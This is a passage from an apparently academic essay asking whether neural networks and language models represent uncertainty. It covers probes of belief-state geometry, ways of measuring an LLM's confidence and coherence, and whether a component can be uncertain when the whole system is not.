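| Functionality | Changes in it go with changes in behaviour |

A copy of the input would pass three of these criteria and fail only invariance. It changes with fog or anything else that makes the bear harder to locate, and everything the system does depends on it. Yet researchers have neglected invariance in the studies most like probing, in which they calculate an animal's uncertainty from its neural activity using a model of how neurons encode the world. Walker and colleagues know of no such study that tested for invariance.

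These studies do better on functionality. In one, researchers used activity in a monkey's visual cortex to decode how uncertain the monkey was about the tilt of a striped pattern. The decoded uncertainty helped predict the monkey's choices even when the pattern's visible properties stayed the same, so it didn't just reflect how faint the pattern was. Lippl and colleagues reply that the monkey's impression of the faintness could vary from trial to trial, and that another part of the brain might turn this impression into uncertainty. Settling the matter would require testing a second source of uncertainty.

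### Belief states in language models

The most detailed search for probabilities inside language models starts from artificial text whose hidden rules the researchers know. One such text repeats a three-part pattern of a 0, a 1, and a random digit. An observer who knows the rule but starts reading at an unknown point must work out their position in the pattern. The belief state is the set of probabilities the observer should assign to the three positions. A belief state in this sense is a property of the text and the rule, whether or not any network represents it.

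An observer who has read "01" knows that the random digit comes next. After "10" there are two possibilities. If the 1 was the random digit, the next digit is 1, and if the 0 was the random digit, the next digit is 0. In both situations 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, after "01" because the next digit is random and after "10" because the observer doesn't know the position. This difference affects the prediction one step later. Whatever follows "01", the digit after that must be 0, but if a 0 follows "10", the digit after that must be 1.

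A network that kept only "fifty-fifty" would have the same problem as the alarm that kept only 10.8. It would predict the next digit as well as possible but lose the information it needed to predict later ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use this reasoning in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* to explain why a model trained only to predict the next token should represent belief states. They trained small transformers on processes of this kind and looked for the belief states in the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to.

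One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and together these points form a fractal. A linear probe fitted to 20 per cent of the data reproduced the fractal on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled which activations belonged to which belief state, the probe's output collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so a probe could not produce the fractal from just any large set of activations. The fractal also appeared only gradually during training, unlike the linear structure Kalburge and Lengyel found in the coordinate transformation networks.

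In another process, two random digits come before a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Its 36 belief states often imply the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the states recovered from the activations closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but only weakly matched those between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). If the network represented only those predictions, belief states that agree on the next digit should have produced similar activations. No single layer contained the whole arrangement of belief states, so the probe needed the activations of all the layers together.

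In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the search to six ordinary language models with up to about nine billion parameters. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 different processes. The models had not been trained on these processes, so they had to infer the rule from the sequence itself. In the best layer, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

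As a control, the researchers also gave the models sequences in which each letter was independent of the others, so there was no hidden state to track. Probes could still recover much of what the letters would have implied about the hidden state if the original process had produced them, because the activations contained the recent letters in a form the probes could use. This is an example of the readout fallacy in a real language model. In most cases, though, the probes did better on the genuine sequences, by an amount that varied with the process roughly as the theory predicted. This extra accuracy is better evidence that the models track the hidden state than the R² of 0.99 is.

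Balcells and colleagues also found that the models did not fully use the information in their activations. For most combinations of model and process, a readout fitted to the activations predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did. Still, when the researchers replaced the belief state in the last ten positions with a different one, the model's predictions moved towards those that the new belief state implied. This effect may have come entirely from the part of the belief state that determines the next-letter probabilities. The experiments do not show whether the rest of the belief state affects anything the model writes later.

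These results support weak representation by Kalburge and Lengyel's standards, since a linear probe finds the belief state. They do not establish strong representation, because finding the belief state does not show that the network has discarded the exact sequence of letters. Shai and colleagues add that they did not test whether the networks update the belief state as probability theory requires. The results fit source invariance fairly well, because many different sequences lead to the same belief state and the probe places their activations close together. There is no evidence yet of probabilistic transfer, because nobody gave the models a second task, such as deciding how much to bet on the next letter.

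A linear probe may also be the wrong tool for some kinds of uncertainty. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that language models encode estimates of a mean and a spread on smooth but curved surfaces. Pushing the activations in a straight line can move them off the surface and change more than researchers intended. So a posterior could be easy for the network's later layers to use even if it does not meet Kalburge and Lengyel's definition of weak representation.

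### Does uncertainty require forgetting?

Suppose the campsite's owner discovers that the microphone was broken all evening. The alarm should go back to the camera's reading, which was 10 metres in one of the earlier examples and 11 in the other. A system with a minimal code can't do this, because it has kept only 10.8 and 0.8, which are the same in both examples. People can often make such corrections. Someone unsure how far away a bear is may remember both what they saw and what they heard, and remembering both doesn't make them any less unsure.

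Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this by applying minimality to particular circuits rather than whole brains, since the eye preserves almost everything that reaches it. They also define the weak kind of representation because they accept that destroying information may be a mistake when an agent does not know what it will need later. Their strong kind is best understood as a test of whether a particular group of units has finished a calculation, so a system could fail it in every layer and still be uncertain.

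A defender of minimality could reply that the alarm had the wrong target. If microphones can break, a proper posterior has to cover the state of the microphone as well as the distance of the bear, and a minimal code for that posterior would keep more of the readings. This is correct, but it means that requiring minimality rules out very little for a language model. Shai and colleagues argue that perfect prediction requires a model to distinguish any two histories that could lead to different futures. For a repeating pattern of three digits, the model has to remember very little. But in ordinary text, almost any name or telephone number might come up again a hundred pages later, so the smallest sufficient code would contain most of the text, and a copycat would be close to minimal.

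Checking which differences in the activations have no effect on the rest of the network is more useful than checking what a probe can recover. Suppose the alarm stores every reading, and the part that controls the siren responds identically to readings of 10 and 14 and readings of 11 and 10, but sounds the siren sooner when the variance rises from 0.8 to 8. The siren then depends on how uncertain the distance is and not on where the uncertainty came from, even though a probe could recover all the readings. This test keeps what is right about minimality but replaces the researcher's probe with a part of the system that uses the activations, as Rosa's condition on outputs and Harding's account of hidden layers both require. It also deals with the copycat, because although a copied layer could feed a siren that behaves this way, the weighing would happen after the copy, and any uncertainty would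 be there too.

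## Which number, if any, is a language model's degree of confidence?

Most researchers who report a language model's confidence use its output rather than its activations. They do this in one of three ways, which Keeling and Street illustrate with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. They can ask the model how confident it is, and it might write "75%". They can ask it who directed the film 100 times and count how often it names Fincher. Or they can ask whether the claim is true or false and look up the probability the model gives to the token "True". If these methods give three different numbers, at most one of them can be the model's degree of confidence.

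### Do researchers mean it literally?

A researcher who writes that a model is 75 per cent confident might be using shorthand for something other than a mental state, and Keeling and Street consider two possibilities. This might be the probability of the next token, but researchers ascribe confidence to models about all sorts of claims, not only about which word comes next. Or it might be a number that engineers find useful. If the number is well calibrated, users can judge from it how far to trust an answer, even if nothing in the model corresponds to it. But Keeling and Street point out that many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, and that some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if having confidence differs from imitating it.

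Keeling and Street allow for exceptions, and *BASIL* (2025) is one. It defines a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities the model states when asked, and does not assume that these correspond to anything inside the model. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), by contrast, treats the model's distribution over possible answers as its "internal belief state", and so assumes what Keeling and Street think needs an argument.

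### The case for credences

The argument they find most promising is an inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Some models can navigate an environment described only in text and then describe its layout. They might do this by having degrees of confidence about where things are, or by using statistical patterns in language, so degrees of confidence are a possible explanation but not yet the best one.

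Probes that decode whether a sentence is true help the argument a little, since they show that the activations contain information about truth. Keeling and Street object that the probes would work just as well if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees. Keeling and Street also give no weight to what models write about their own confidence, because models learn to write by imitating people, who do have credences.

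*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers better evidence that there is something in a model that comes in degrees. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three subjects, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease and whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. Three of the prompts asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. They then assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 responses to a case, estimated it from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference.

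This is about as much evidence as a behaviourist about credences could want. A mentalist also requires a state inside the model that plays the role of the hidden number. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

### What temperature does to the numbers

Even if models do have credences, it is unclear whether any of the three methods measures them. When a model writes "75%", the decoder has picked those tokens at random from several possible ones, so the same model might have written "90%". Keeling and Street conclude that a single report cannot directly indicate a credence. A hundred reports that cluster around 95% would be more informative.

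The frequency of an answer and the probability of a token both depend on the temperature, which divides the raw scores just as it does in temperature scaling. In a language model, it is often a setting that the user can change to make the text more or less predictable. If three possible answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
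| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

If these probabilities were the model's credences, a user could make it less sure of a historical fact by moving a slider.

The rule for picking tokens also affects how certain the model looks. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. With a temperature of 1 and p set to 0.6, answer A's probability alone exceeds p, so the model gives that answer every time and looks completely certain.

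Keeling and Street defend the measurements by replying that one setting is not arbitrary. Training normally uses a temperature of 1, so the probabilities at that temperature are the ones that were adjusted to fit real text. Sampling from all the tokens, with p set to 1, then reproduces those probabilities. This is a good defence for a model that has only learned to predict text, but it is weaker for a chatbot, because reinforcement learning has since changed the probabilities.

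Keeling and Street see no reason yet to think that a credence of 0.95 would make a model name Fincher 95 times out of 100, even at the right settings. A person who was 95 per cent sure would probably name Fincher every time.

### From tokens to claims

Token probabilities also need a principle that connects a word such as "Yes" to a claim. To compare the principles that Keeling and Street examine, suppose that someone asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and that it gives these invented probabilities to the next token:

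- "Yes": 0.55
- "Sure", "Absolutely" and other synonyms of "Yes": 0.15
- "No" and its synonyms: 0.10
- "Probably": 0.12
- "Unsure": 0.05
- irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle": 0.03

| Bridge principle | Credence in the claim | Result here | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | p("Yes") | 0.55 | "Sure" affirms the claim too |
| Additive | Σ p(t), over "Yes" and its synonyms | 0.70 | Some probability goes to "triangle", so "yes" and "no" do not add up to 1 |
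| Normalised | Σ p(t) over "Yes" and its synonyms, divided by the same sum plus Σ p(t) over "No" and its synonyms | 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 | "Probably" is left out, although it expresses an attitude to the claim |

The normalised principle can go badly wrong. If a model gave "Probably" a probability of 0.99, "Yes" 0.009 and "No" 0.001, the principle would assign it a credence of 0.9 while ignoring the answer that had 99 per cent of the probability. Including "Probably" is also difficult, because the word expresses a degree of confidence and has its own probability. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two.

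Rewording the question causes trouble for all three principles. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, but a model can give "Yes" a different probability after each. A principle therefore needs a justification for the wording it uses or, if it averages over many wordings, for treating the average as the credence. *Are language models rational?* is more optimistic. It proposes its own principle, the Minimal Assent Connection, which derives strength of belief from next-token probabilities alone, and argues that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others.

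### Random answers and unsure answers

Counting how often a model repeats an answer avoids the problem of synonyms, because researchers can group responses by meaning. But answers can vary for reasons other than uncertainty. Someone who knows every capital in Europe and is asked to name one might say "Rome" today and "Oslo" tomorrow without being unsure of either. Conversely, if the decoder always picks the most probable token, the model will repeat the same answer even when another token is almost as probable.

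*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) formally distinguishes a model's credence from its generation distribution. The credence, c, is the probability the model assigns to an answer's being correct, so its uncertainty is about the world. The generation distribution, g, is the probability that a sampled response gives that answer, and its randomness comes from the decoder. Researchers who estimate confidence from repeated samples assume that g equals c, usually without saying so.

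Although g isn't c by definition, it can be informative. Matta and colleagues asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,500 factual questions, 16 times each, and measured confidence in all three ways. A correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one 82.5 per cent of the time when the score was agreement between samples, 55.9 per cent when it was stated confidence, and 59.6 per cent when it was the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The last two scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1.

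They also tested whether each kind of score could come from a coherent set of credences. Some tests used two-step questions, such as "Who is the mayor of the city that hosted the 2012 Olympics?", whose second step is "Who is the mayor of London?"

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Confidence in all the rival answers to a question adds up to 1 | The total was off by 5.055 on average for stated confidence and by 4.132 for the probability of "True" |
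| Confidence in a two-step question equals confidence in the first step times confidence in the second, given the first | Agreement between samples was off by 0.257 on average |
| Confidence in a two-step question is never higher than in its second step alone | Agreement between samples broke this rule for 31 per cent of questions |
| Confidence stays the same when the question is reworded | Agreement between samples changed by 0.163 on average |

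The first result is the most striking, since a model that was certain of six rival answers would produce a total of about 6. But the model rated each answer separately, and for stated confidence it rated each one just after giving it, so it never had to weigh the rivals against each other. Agreement between samples passes this test automatically, because the shares of 16 samples always add up to 1. Stated confidence came within 0.060 on the multiplication test mainly because most of its values were near 1, and the product of two values near 1 is also near 1.

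The violations in scores based on agreement between samples are also hard to interpret, because Matta and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which can create a violation by itself. Suppose a model is 0.8 confident about each of two steps and 0.64 confident about the whole, which is coherent because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Suppose also that its answers would have exactly these frequencies at a temperature of 1. If each question has two possible answers, a temperature of 0.5 changes the frequencies from 0.8 to 0.94 and from 0.64 to 0.76. The product of the two steps is now 0.89, so the score for the whole is 0.13 too low.

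Chance may also explain some of the 31 per cent. If a model's answers agreed 75 per cent of the time on both a two-step question and its second step, 16 samples of each would make the model appear more confident on the two-step question in about 42 per cent of cases. Matta and colleagues argue that their violations are not noise, because the differences between reworded questions grew when they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16, but this evidence doesn't cover two-step questions. They accept that any violation could come from either an incoherent credence or a difference between g and c.

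### Do stated probabilities fit together?

Other recent tests mostly use stated probabilities. One method looks for a Dutch book, a set of bets at the model's own odds on which the model would lose money whatever happened. Such a set exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a share's next-day return was to fall within certain ranges, putting each question in a separate conversation. In one of the worst cases, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and a small movement in either direction 0.8167. At those prices, someone could buy £1 bets on the fall and on the rise for 78.33 pence in total, sell a £1 bet on either happening for 81.67 pence, and keep the 3.34 pence difference whatever the share did. The guaranteed profit per pound staked averaged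 0.2 pence for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and about 20 pence for the least coherent.

Random sampling explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. The model became less coherent when the user mentioned having coffee that morning. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 ranges in a single prompt, nearly all the incoherence disappeared.

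Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10 per cent of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one of 30. The researchers suggest that the models can apply the rules but have no persistent representation shared across conversations. Coherence within one conversation is weak evidence of credences, because a model with its own answers of 0.40 and 0.38 already in the conversation only has to add them up, which it could also do with figures someone else had made up.

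The newest models are much more coherent across separate conversations. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as newspaper reports on whether a textile plant would close, with each paper's record of accuracy. A paper is either careful or careless, and a coherent model's direct estimate should match the one it implies by way of the paper's reliability:

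P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes | careful) + P(careless) × P(closes | careless)

In one example, the correct values are 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The two sides of the equation differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points in GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates and 1.9 in Claude Opus 5.5's, although each model gave every estimate in a separate conversation.

A model can pass this test without any settled opinion about the plant by working out the right answer from the records each time. Questions that describe reliability only in words, such as "most sources are careful", are more revealing because models have to choose their own numbers. Even on the hardest of these, the inconsistency was modest. For probabilities near 50 per cent, the average gap was equivalent to about 4 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6 for Claude Opus 5.5.

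Passing such tests doesn't prove that one set of credences underlies all the answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its own checks cover only pairs of claims. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cat each voted yes or no, and that a model is certain that Ann and Bob voted differently, that Bob and Cat voted differently, and that Ann and Cat voted differently. Checking these opinions in pairs would reveal no inconsistency, but they cannot all be true. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that some incoherence is inevitable in anything that works by predicting the next word. Even if that is right, some incoherence is inevitable in people too.

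### No credence, or an incoherent one?

A failed test doesn't show that a model has no credence, because the credence might be incoherent or the measurement might be poor. People who commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, still have degrees of belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allows that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent.

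The pattern of failures can help decide between these explanations. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, which suggests a noisy report of something fairly coherent. Gemini's gaps more often had the same sign across wordings of a given question, as one would expect if the credences themselves were incoherent.

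Neither description fits the effect of the coffee well. A person might change their mind between two questions, but a model's weights stay the same and each new conversation starts fresh, so only the prompt can have made the difference. If irrelevant remarks move a model's answer only slightly around a stable value, that value is a reasonable candidate for its credence in the claim, but if they could push the answer anywhere, no number would count as its credence.

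By this standard, Smolin and Wilder's strongest models have a good candidate for a degree of confidence, because one hidden number predicts most of how they respond to a case, while weaker models have a much poorer one. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other responses together. That is surprisingly good, since Keeling and Street trusted this measurement least and it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones in the Qwen model. Asking a model for the probability of an event also seems a fairer test than asking it to rate an answer it has just given.

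However, the candidate number may not belong to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The same weights can therefore produce a degree of confidence that is fairly stable within a conversation but differs between conversations.

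## Can part of a system be uncertain when the whole is not?

A network's degree of confidence can be steady and still have no influence on the system around it. Suppose the campsite alarm records that there is a bear whenever the classifier's number for "bear" is above 0.8. The classifier outputs 0.85, so the alarm records a bear. It then sounds the siren, locks the food store, and works out which tents are in danger, all without using the 0.85 again. Rosa describes a case of this form and calls it a level split, because a part of the system seems uncertain while the whole acts and reasons as if it were sure.

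Rosa's other example is a symbolic program that stores sentences with their probabilities. It has calculated a probability of 0.96 that Quentin will make a new film, and it stores that figure in its model of the world. Another line of the program makes it state any sentence with a probability above 0.95 without giving the number. If someone asks about Quentin, the program answers that he will make the film. It would seem certain to someone who judged it by what it types, but slightly unsure to someone who read its memory.

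### Is the doubt missing or ignored?

Rosa compares two verdicts on these cases. The First Solution is that neither system contains any uncertainty, because the 0.85 and the 0.96 do not do what uncertainty does. The Second Solution is that the numbers are uncertainty, so the larger system that contains them is uncertain too, even though it ignores that uncertainty.

The idea of ignored doubt fits the way people criticize such systems. If the alarm wakes the whole campsite because of a large dog, and the owner finds the 0.85 in its log, the owner will naturally complain that the alarm had a doubt and ignored it. Rosa grants that we seem entitled to this complaint, and that the First Solution rules it out. The idea also separates faults that need different remedies. A doctor who never thinks of a rare disease needs to learn more medicine, while one who suspects it and sends the patient home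 anyway only needs to heed her own suspicion. Similarly, an engineer can repair the alarm by rewriting one rule, because the alarm already produces a useful number, but an alarm whose classifier outputs 1 for every large animal needs retraining.

The functionalist argument is that the alarm lacks doubt because the 0.85 doesn't make it hesitate, look again or qualify anything. Rosa adds that people who demand more uncertainty from AI systems want the systems to behave like uncertain agents. Nobody who complained about a reckless alarm would be satisfied if the manufacturer pointed to the 0.85 in its memory.

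The First Solution also allows more criticism of the alarm than it first seems to. Given the alarm's information, there is a 15 per cent chance that there is no bear, but the alarm has no doubt that there is one. This is epistemic uncertainty without subjective uncertainty. A defender of the First Solution can therefore still call the alarm overconfident, but can't accuse it of ignoring its own doubt.

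### When does a whole inherit a doubt?

One of Rosa's two objections to the Second Solution concerns systems in which more than one component works on the same question. The alarm could have a second network, which uses a heat camera, and a program that follows whichever network is certain. If the photograph network outputs 0.85 for "bear" and the heat network outputs 1, the alarm as a whole doesn't seem to be in doubt, although the Second Solution counts the photograph network as uncertain. Defenders of the Second Solution therefore have to explain why the alarm is uncertain when a cut-off overrides the photograph network's uncertainty but not when another network does.

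Defenders of the Second Solution could reply that it depends on whether anything settled the doubt. Someone who half recognises a face across a room and then reads the person's name badge isn't ignoring their earlier doubt, because the badge settled it. A reliable heat camera likewise settles the doubt about the photograph. The 0.8 rule supplies no new evidence, so it overrides the doubt without settling it. I think this reply would work if the Second Solution could accept that a part can be uncertain when the whole is not. The reply commits its defenders to that, because the photograph network still outputs 0.85, which they call uncertainty, and they now agree that the alarm is not uncertain.

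The other objection concerns a single unit in a network that predicts rain. The unit's total input registers the probability of rain, and the unit outputs 1 if that total is at least 0.6 and 0 otherwise. When the total is 0.7, it outputs 1. According to Rosa, the network has then jumped to the conclusion that it will rain and is not uncertain about it. A defender of the Second Solution can consistently agree, but must then explain why the network's 0.7 is not an ignored doubt if the alarm's 0.85 is.

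This objection is harder to answer because an engineer can turn one case into the other. Adding a unit to the bear classifier that switches on when the output for "bear" is above 0.8 moves the rule inside the network without changing the system's calculation. It would be strange if the alarm ignored a doubt before the change and there was no doubt to ignore afterwards. The defender could insist that the rain network does have a doubt and suppresses it. But then a smoke detector might also be suppressing doubts about whether there is a fire, since it too turns a graded signal into a yes or a no.

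Rosa also prefers the First Solution because it is simpler, giving the same verdict in all these cases for the same reason, with no need for an account of inheritance. But simplicity is a reason to prefer it only if the verdicts are right, and the alarm and the film program differ in a way that should matter to a functionalist.

### Acting on a guess and treating it as settled

Acting on a claim is different from treating it as certain, and a cut-off of 0.8 is compatible with either. Say that the alarm gains 1 by sounding the siren when there is a bear, loses L by sounding it when there is none, and neither gains nor loses by staying silent. At a confidence of 0.85, the expected value of sounding it is

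0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × L

This is positive only if L is below 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

| Cost of a false alarm, L | Expected value at a confidence of 0.85 | Expected value if the bear is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.65 | 1 |
| 100 | −14.15 | 1 |

If a false alarm always carries a penalty of 4, a sensible but unsure agent should sound the siren whenever its confidence is above 4/5, which is exactly the 0.8 rule. But on an icy night, when campers might run out onto a cliff path, the penalty could be 10, and an agent with a confidence of 0.85 should keep quiet or take another picture. An alarm that still sounds the siren, however high the penalty, acts as if a bear were certainly there.

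The test works only if the alarm has the information about the cliff and can use it. Without that information, even an unsure agent might sound the siren, because it would expect a false alarm to do little harm.

People also take things for granted that they are not certain of. Wimmer (2021) discusses a view held by Ross and Schroeder, on which someone who believes a claim is disposed to treat it as true in their reasoning, but goes back to their degree of confidence and treats it as merely likely when the possible harm from a mistake is on their mind. For example, someone who is 85 per cent sure that a shop is open may walk there without thinking about probabilities if it is on the corner, but will phone first if it is two hours away. Taking the claim for granted on the short walk doesn't show that they had no doubt, because they could still take the doubt into account when a mistake mattered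 more. The alarm can't do this if its rule replaces the 0.85 with a plain "bear", because it no longer has the probability to use.

The way the alarm combines its conclusions is a second sign that it treats them as settled. Another network might give a probability of 0.85 that the food store is open. If the two claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The rule would reject the combined claim if a network submitted it with that probability. But the alarm has already accepted each claim separately, so it can infer that both are true. With five independent claims at 0.85, the probability that all are true is only about 0.44, and the alarm would still treat all five as true.

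The film program does better, because its doubt shows in its behaviour when someone asks the right question. If it also has a probability of 0.96 for an unrelated film by another director, it will state flatly that each film will be made. But when someone asks whether both will be made, it can multiply the two stored probabilities, get 0.92 and report that figure, because it is below the program's cut-off of 0.95.

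Rosa nevertheless favours denying that the program is uncertain about Quentin at any level, partly because uncertain speakers usually hedge, but this seems too strict. By the same arithmetic as for the siren, a speaker who is 96 per cent sure should make a flat assertion rather than stay silent, unless a mistake would do more than 24 times as much harm as a correct statement would do good. Many people would assert something at that level of confidence and still decline to bet their house on it. If the program uses the 0.96 in its other calculations and changes it when it gets news about Quentin, one blunt sentence is poor evidence that it has no doubt.

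### The same classifier in two alarms

The First Solution is more plausible for the alarm that discards its number, but it implies that whether the classifier is uncertain depends on what it is attached to. If the owner replaces the 0.8 rule with a machine that takes a second picture whenever the output is between 0.2 and 0.9, the next output of 0.85 counts as uncertainty, even though the network hasn't changed.

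Lewis faced a similar complaint about his theory that pain is the state that usually has pain's causes and effects in a population. In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott quotes a 1986 objection by the philosopher Owens, who imagined that Mary's body stays exactly the same while her community varies. In some communities, her physical state plays the role of pain in the other members, while in others a different state does. Lewis's theory then seems to imply that Mary is in pain in only some of these communities. Elliott replies that the relevant population also includes people in similar possible situations, so it doesn't change with Mary's neighbours.

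The complaint is weaker against Rosa, because connecting a classifier to a different alarm changes what its output does, while moving Mary to another community need not change what her own state does.

Lewis's theory is more useful to the Second Solution because it allows for exceptions such as the madman's pain, so the alarm's 0.85 might also be a real doubt that lacks its usual effects. The familiar difficulty is that networks have no normal population in which the state has those effects. Elliott identifies another problem that would remain even if they had one.

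If a theory allows exceptions, it may not determine which cases are the exceptions. In Elliott's example, six mice each have five neurons, of types a and b. The three mice with mostly a-type neurons behave in one way and the other three in another. Under a theory of mouse psychology, there are two mental states, each of which typically produces one of these behaviours. The obvious way to assign the states is by the majority type of each mouse's neurons. But if the theory allows one exception for each state, a mouse from one group can swap places with a mouse from the other, and the theory will fit just as well. Any given mouse is then either a typical case of one state or an atypical case of the other, and nothing determines which.

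The reckless alarm could similarly be a typical case of certainty or an atypical case of doubt. Elliott doesn't reject functionalism over this, and discusses preferring more natural ways of grouping physical states, though that has difficulties too. For alarms, it isn't obvious which grouping is more natural. Grouping them by what happens inside when the classifier outputs 0.85 favours the Second Solution, while grouping them by what happens after they record a plain "bear" favours the First.

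### An unsure analyst in a confident company

Neither solution allows a part to be uncertain when the whole is not, yet people in organisations are often uncertain when the organisation is not. Suppose an analyst tells a mining company that a new mine has an 85 per cent chance of making a profit. The company approves anything above 80 per cent, so it approves the mine and treats the profit as certain in every later plan. The analyst is plainly unsure, since she meanwhile asks a geologist for another sample and decides not to put her own savings into the mine. If the First Solution applied to her, she would not count as uncertain, because the company does nothing with her doubt. If people said that the company ignored its own doubts, they could easily mean that it ignored hers.

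A whole system can also be uncertain when its parts are not. For example, one analyst is certain that a mine will make a profit, another is certain that it won't, and the company's board postpones the decision. The company is undecided although neither analyst is. A program that waits whenever several confident networks disagree has the same structure.

Rosa mentions the possibility that the network is uncertain and the whole system isn't, but the comparison of the two solutions leaves it out. This view deals easily with the heat camera, since the whole does not have to inherit anything from its parts. It still needs a test for when a part is uncertain, or the unit in the rain network would qualify. The analyst example suggests that a part is uncertain when its state has the right effects within that part. Her doubt has those effects on her own thinking and behaviour, whatever the company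 does. The bear classifier's output has no such effects within the classifier, so this view agrees with the First Solution about the simple alarm. But if a language model checked a source, found it unclear and added a warning to its answer, and other software then deleted the warning, the model could be uncertain even though the finished product showed no doubt.

Philosophers have long argued about whether parts of a person can have attitudes. Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* describes how critics accused psychologists of a fallacy for attributing mental states to parts of people. Water is wet although its hydrogen and oxygen atoms aren't, and similarly a person can have thoughts that their parts don't have. Dennett, who introduced the distinction between explanations of whole people and explanations of their subsystems in 1969, replied that psychologists may use the same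 terms for a part if it behaves enough like a person. By that standard, a component that looks again when its evidence is poor is a much better candidate for uncertainty than one that only produces a number.

Drayson also describes two later views that bear on level splits. William Lycan proposed that a person has a belief when one of their "appropriate" departments is in a certain state. This resembles the Second Solution, since the whole gets its attitude from a part. Anyone using it to answer the heat-camera objection would have to say which departments are appropriate. Stephen Stich pointed to states that never become the person's beliefs. Early stages of vision, for instance, use information about light intensity to find edges, but people cannot use that information in their reasoning or speech. Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief, and held that beliefs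 belong to a subsystem whose states can combine in inference.

Stich's distinction separates Rosa's two examples. Once the alarm has applied the 0.8 rule, it cannot use the 0.85 in any further reasoning, whereas the film program can combine the 0.96 with every other probability it has. So the film program as a whole is a reasonable candidate for being uncertain, while the alarm only contains an estimate.

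### Tilts that nobody sees

Part of a person's visual system may be uncertain about something when the person is not. Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, points out that neurons that respond most strongly to vertical stripes also respond to stripes tilted by up to 30 degrees either way. Some researchers interpret the different levels of activity as probabilities for different tilts. Yet vertical stripes don't look at all tilted to someone who looks straight at them in good light. One explanation is that unconscious vision represents several possible tilts, each with a probability, and conscious perception selects from them.

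Block prefers an explanation in which the part doesn't represent probabilities. Groups of neurons compete, and the person sees the result, which is sometimes a single winner and sometimes an average. One group can be more likely to win without either group representing a probability, just as one wrestler can be more likely to beat another. Pea plants show that even a sensible response to risk doesn't require such a representation. Researchers split the roots of individual plants between two pots, one with constant nutrient levels and one with fluctuating levels. The plants grew more root in the constant pot when nutrients were plentiful and more in the fluctuating pot when they were scarce. The theory of risk predicts this behavior, but the plants have no nervous system, and nobody has found anything in them that represents uncertainty.

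The evidence about people is better. Van Bergen and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how uncertain the visual cortex was about the angle of some stripes. When the estimated uncertainty was high, people's reports of the angle varied more and were more biased towards oblique angles. Block replies that the scans might have measured competition between neurons. A functionalist can accept both descriptions, because competition does part of the job of uncertainty if it makes a person rely more on other information when the evidence is poor. Steven Gross gives Block a different reply. He says the probabilities may be either in what a state represents or in the attitude towards that content. A visual state could represent a 0.7 probability that the stripes are vertical, or it could represent vertical stripes with a strength of 0.7. The state itself is less than fully committed to the stripes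 being vertical only in the second case.

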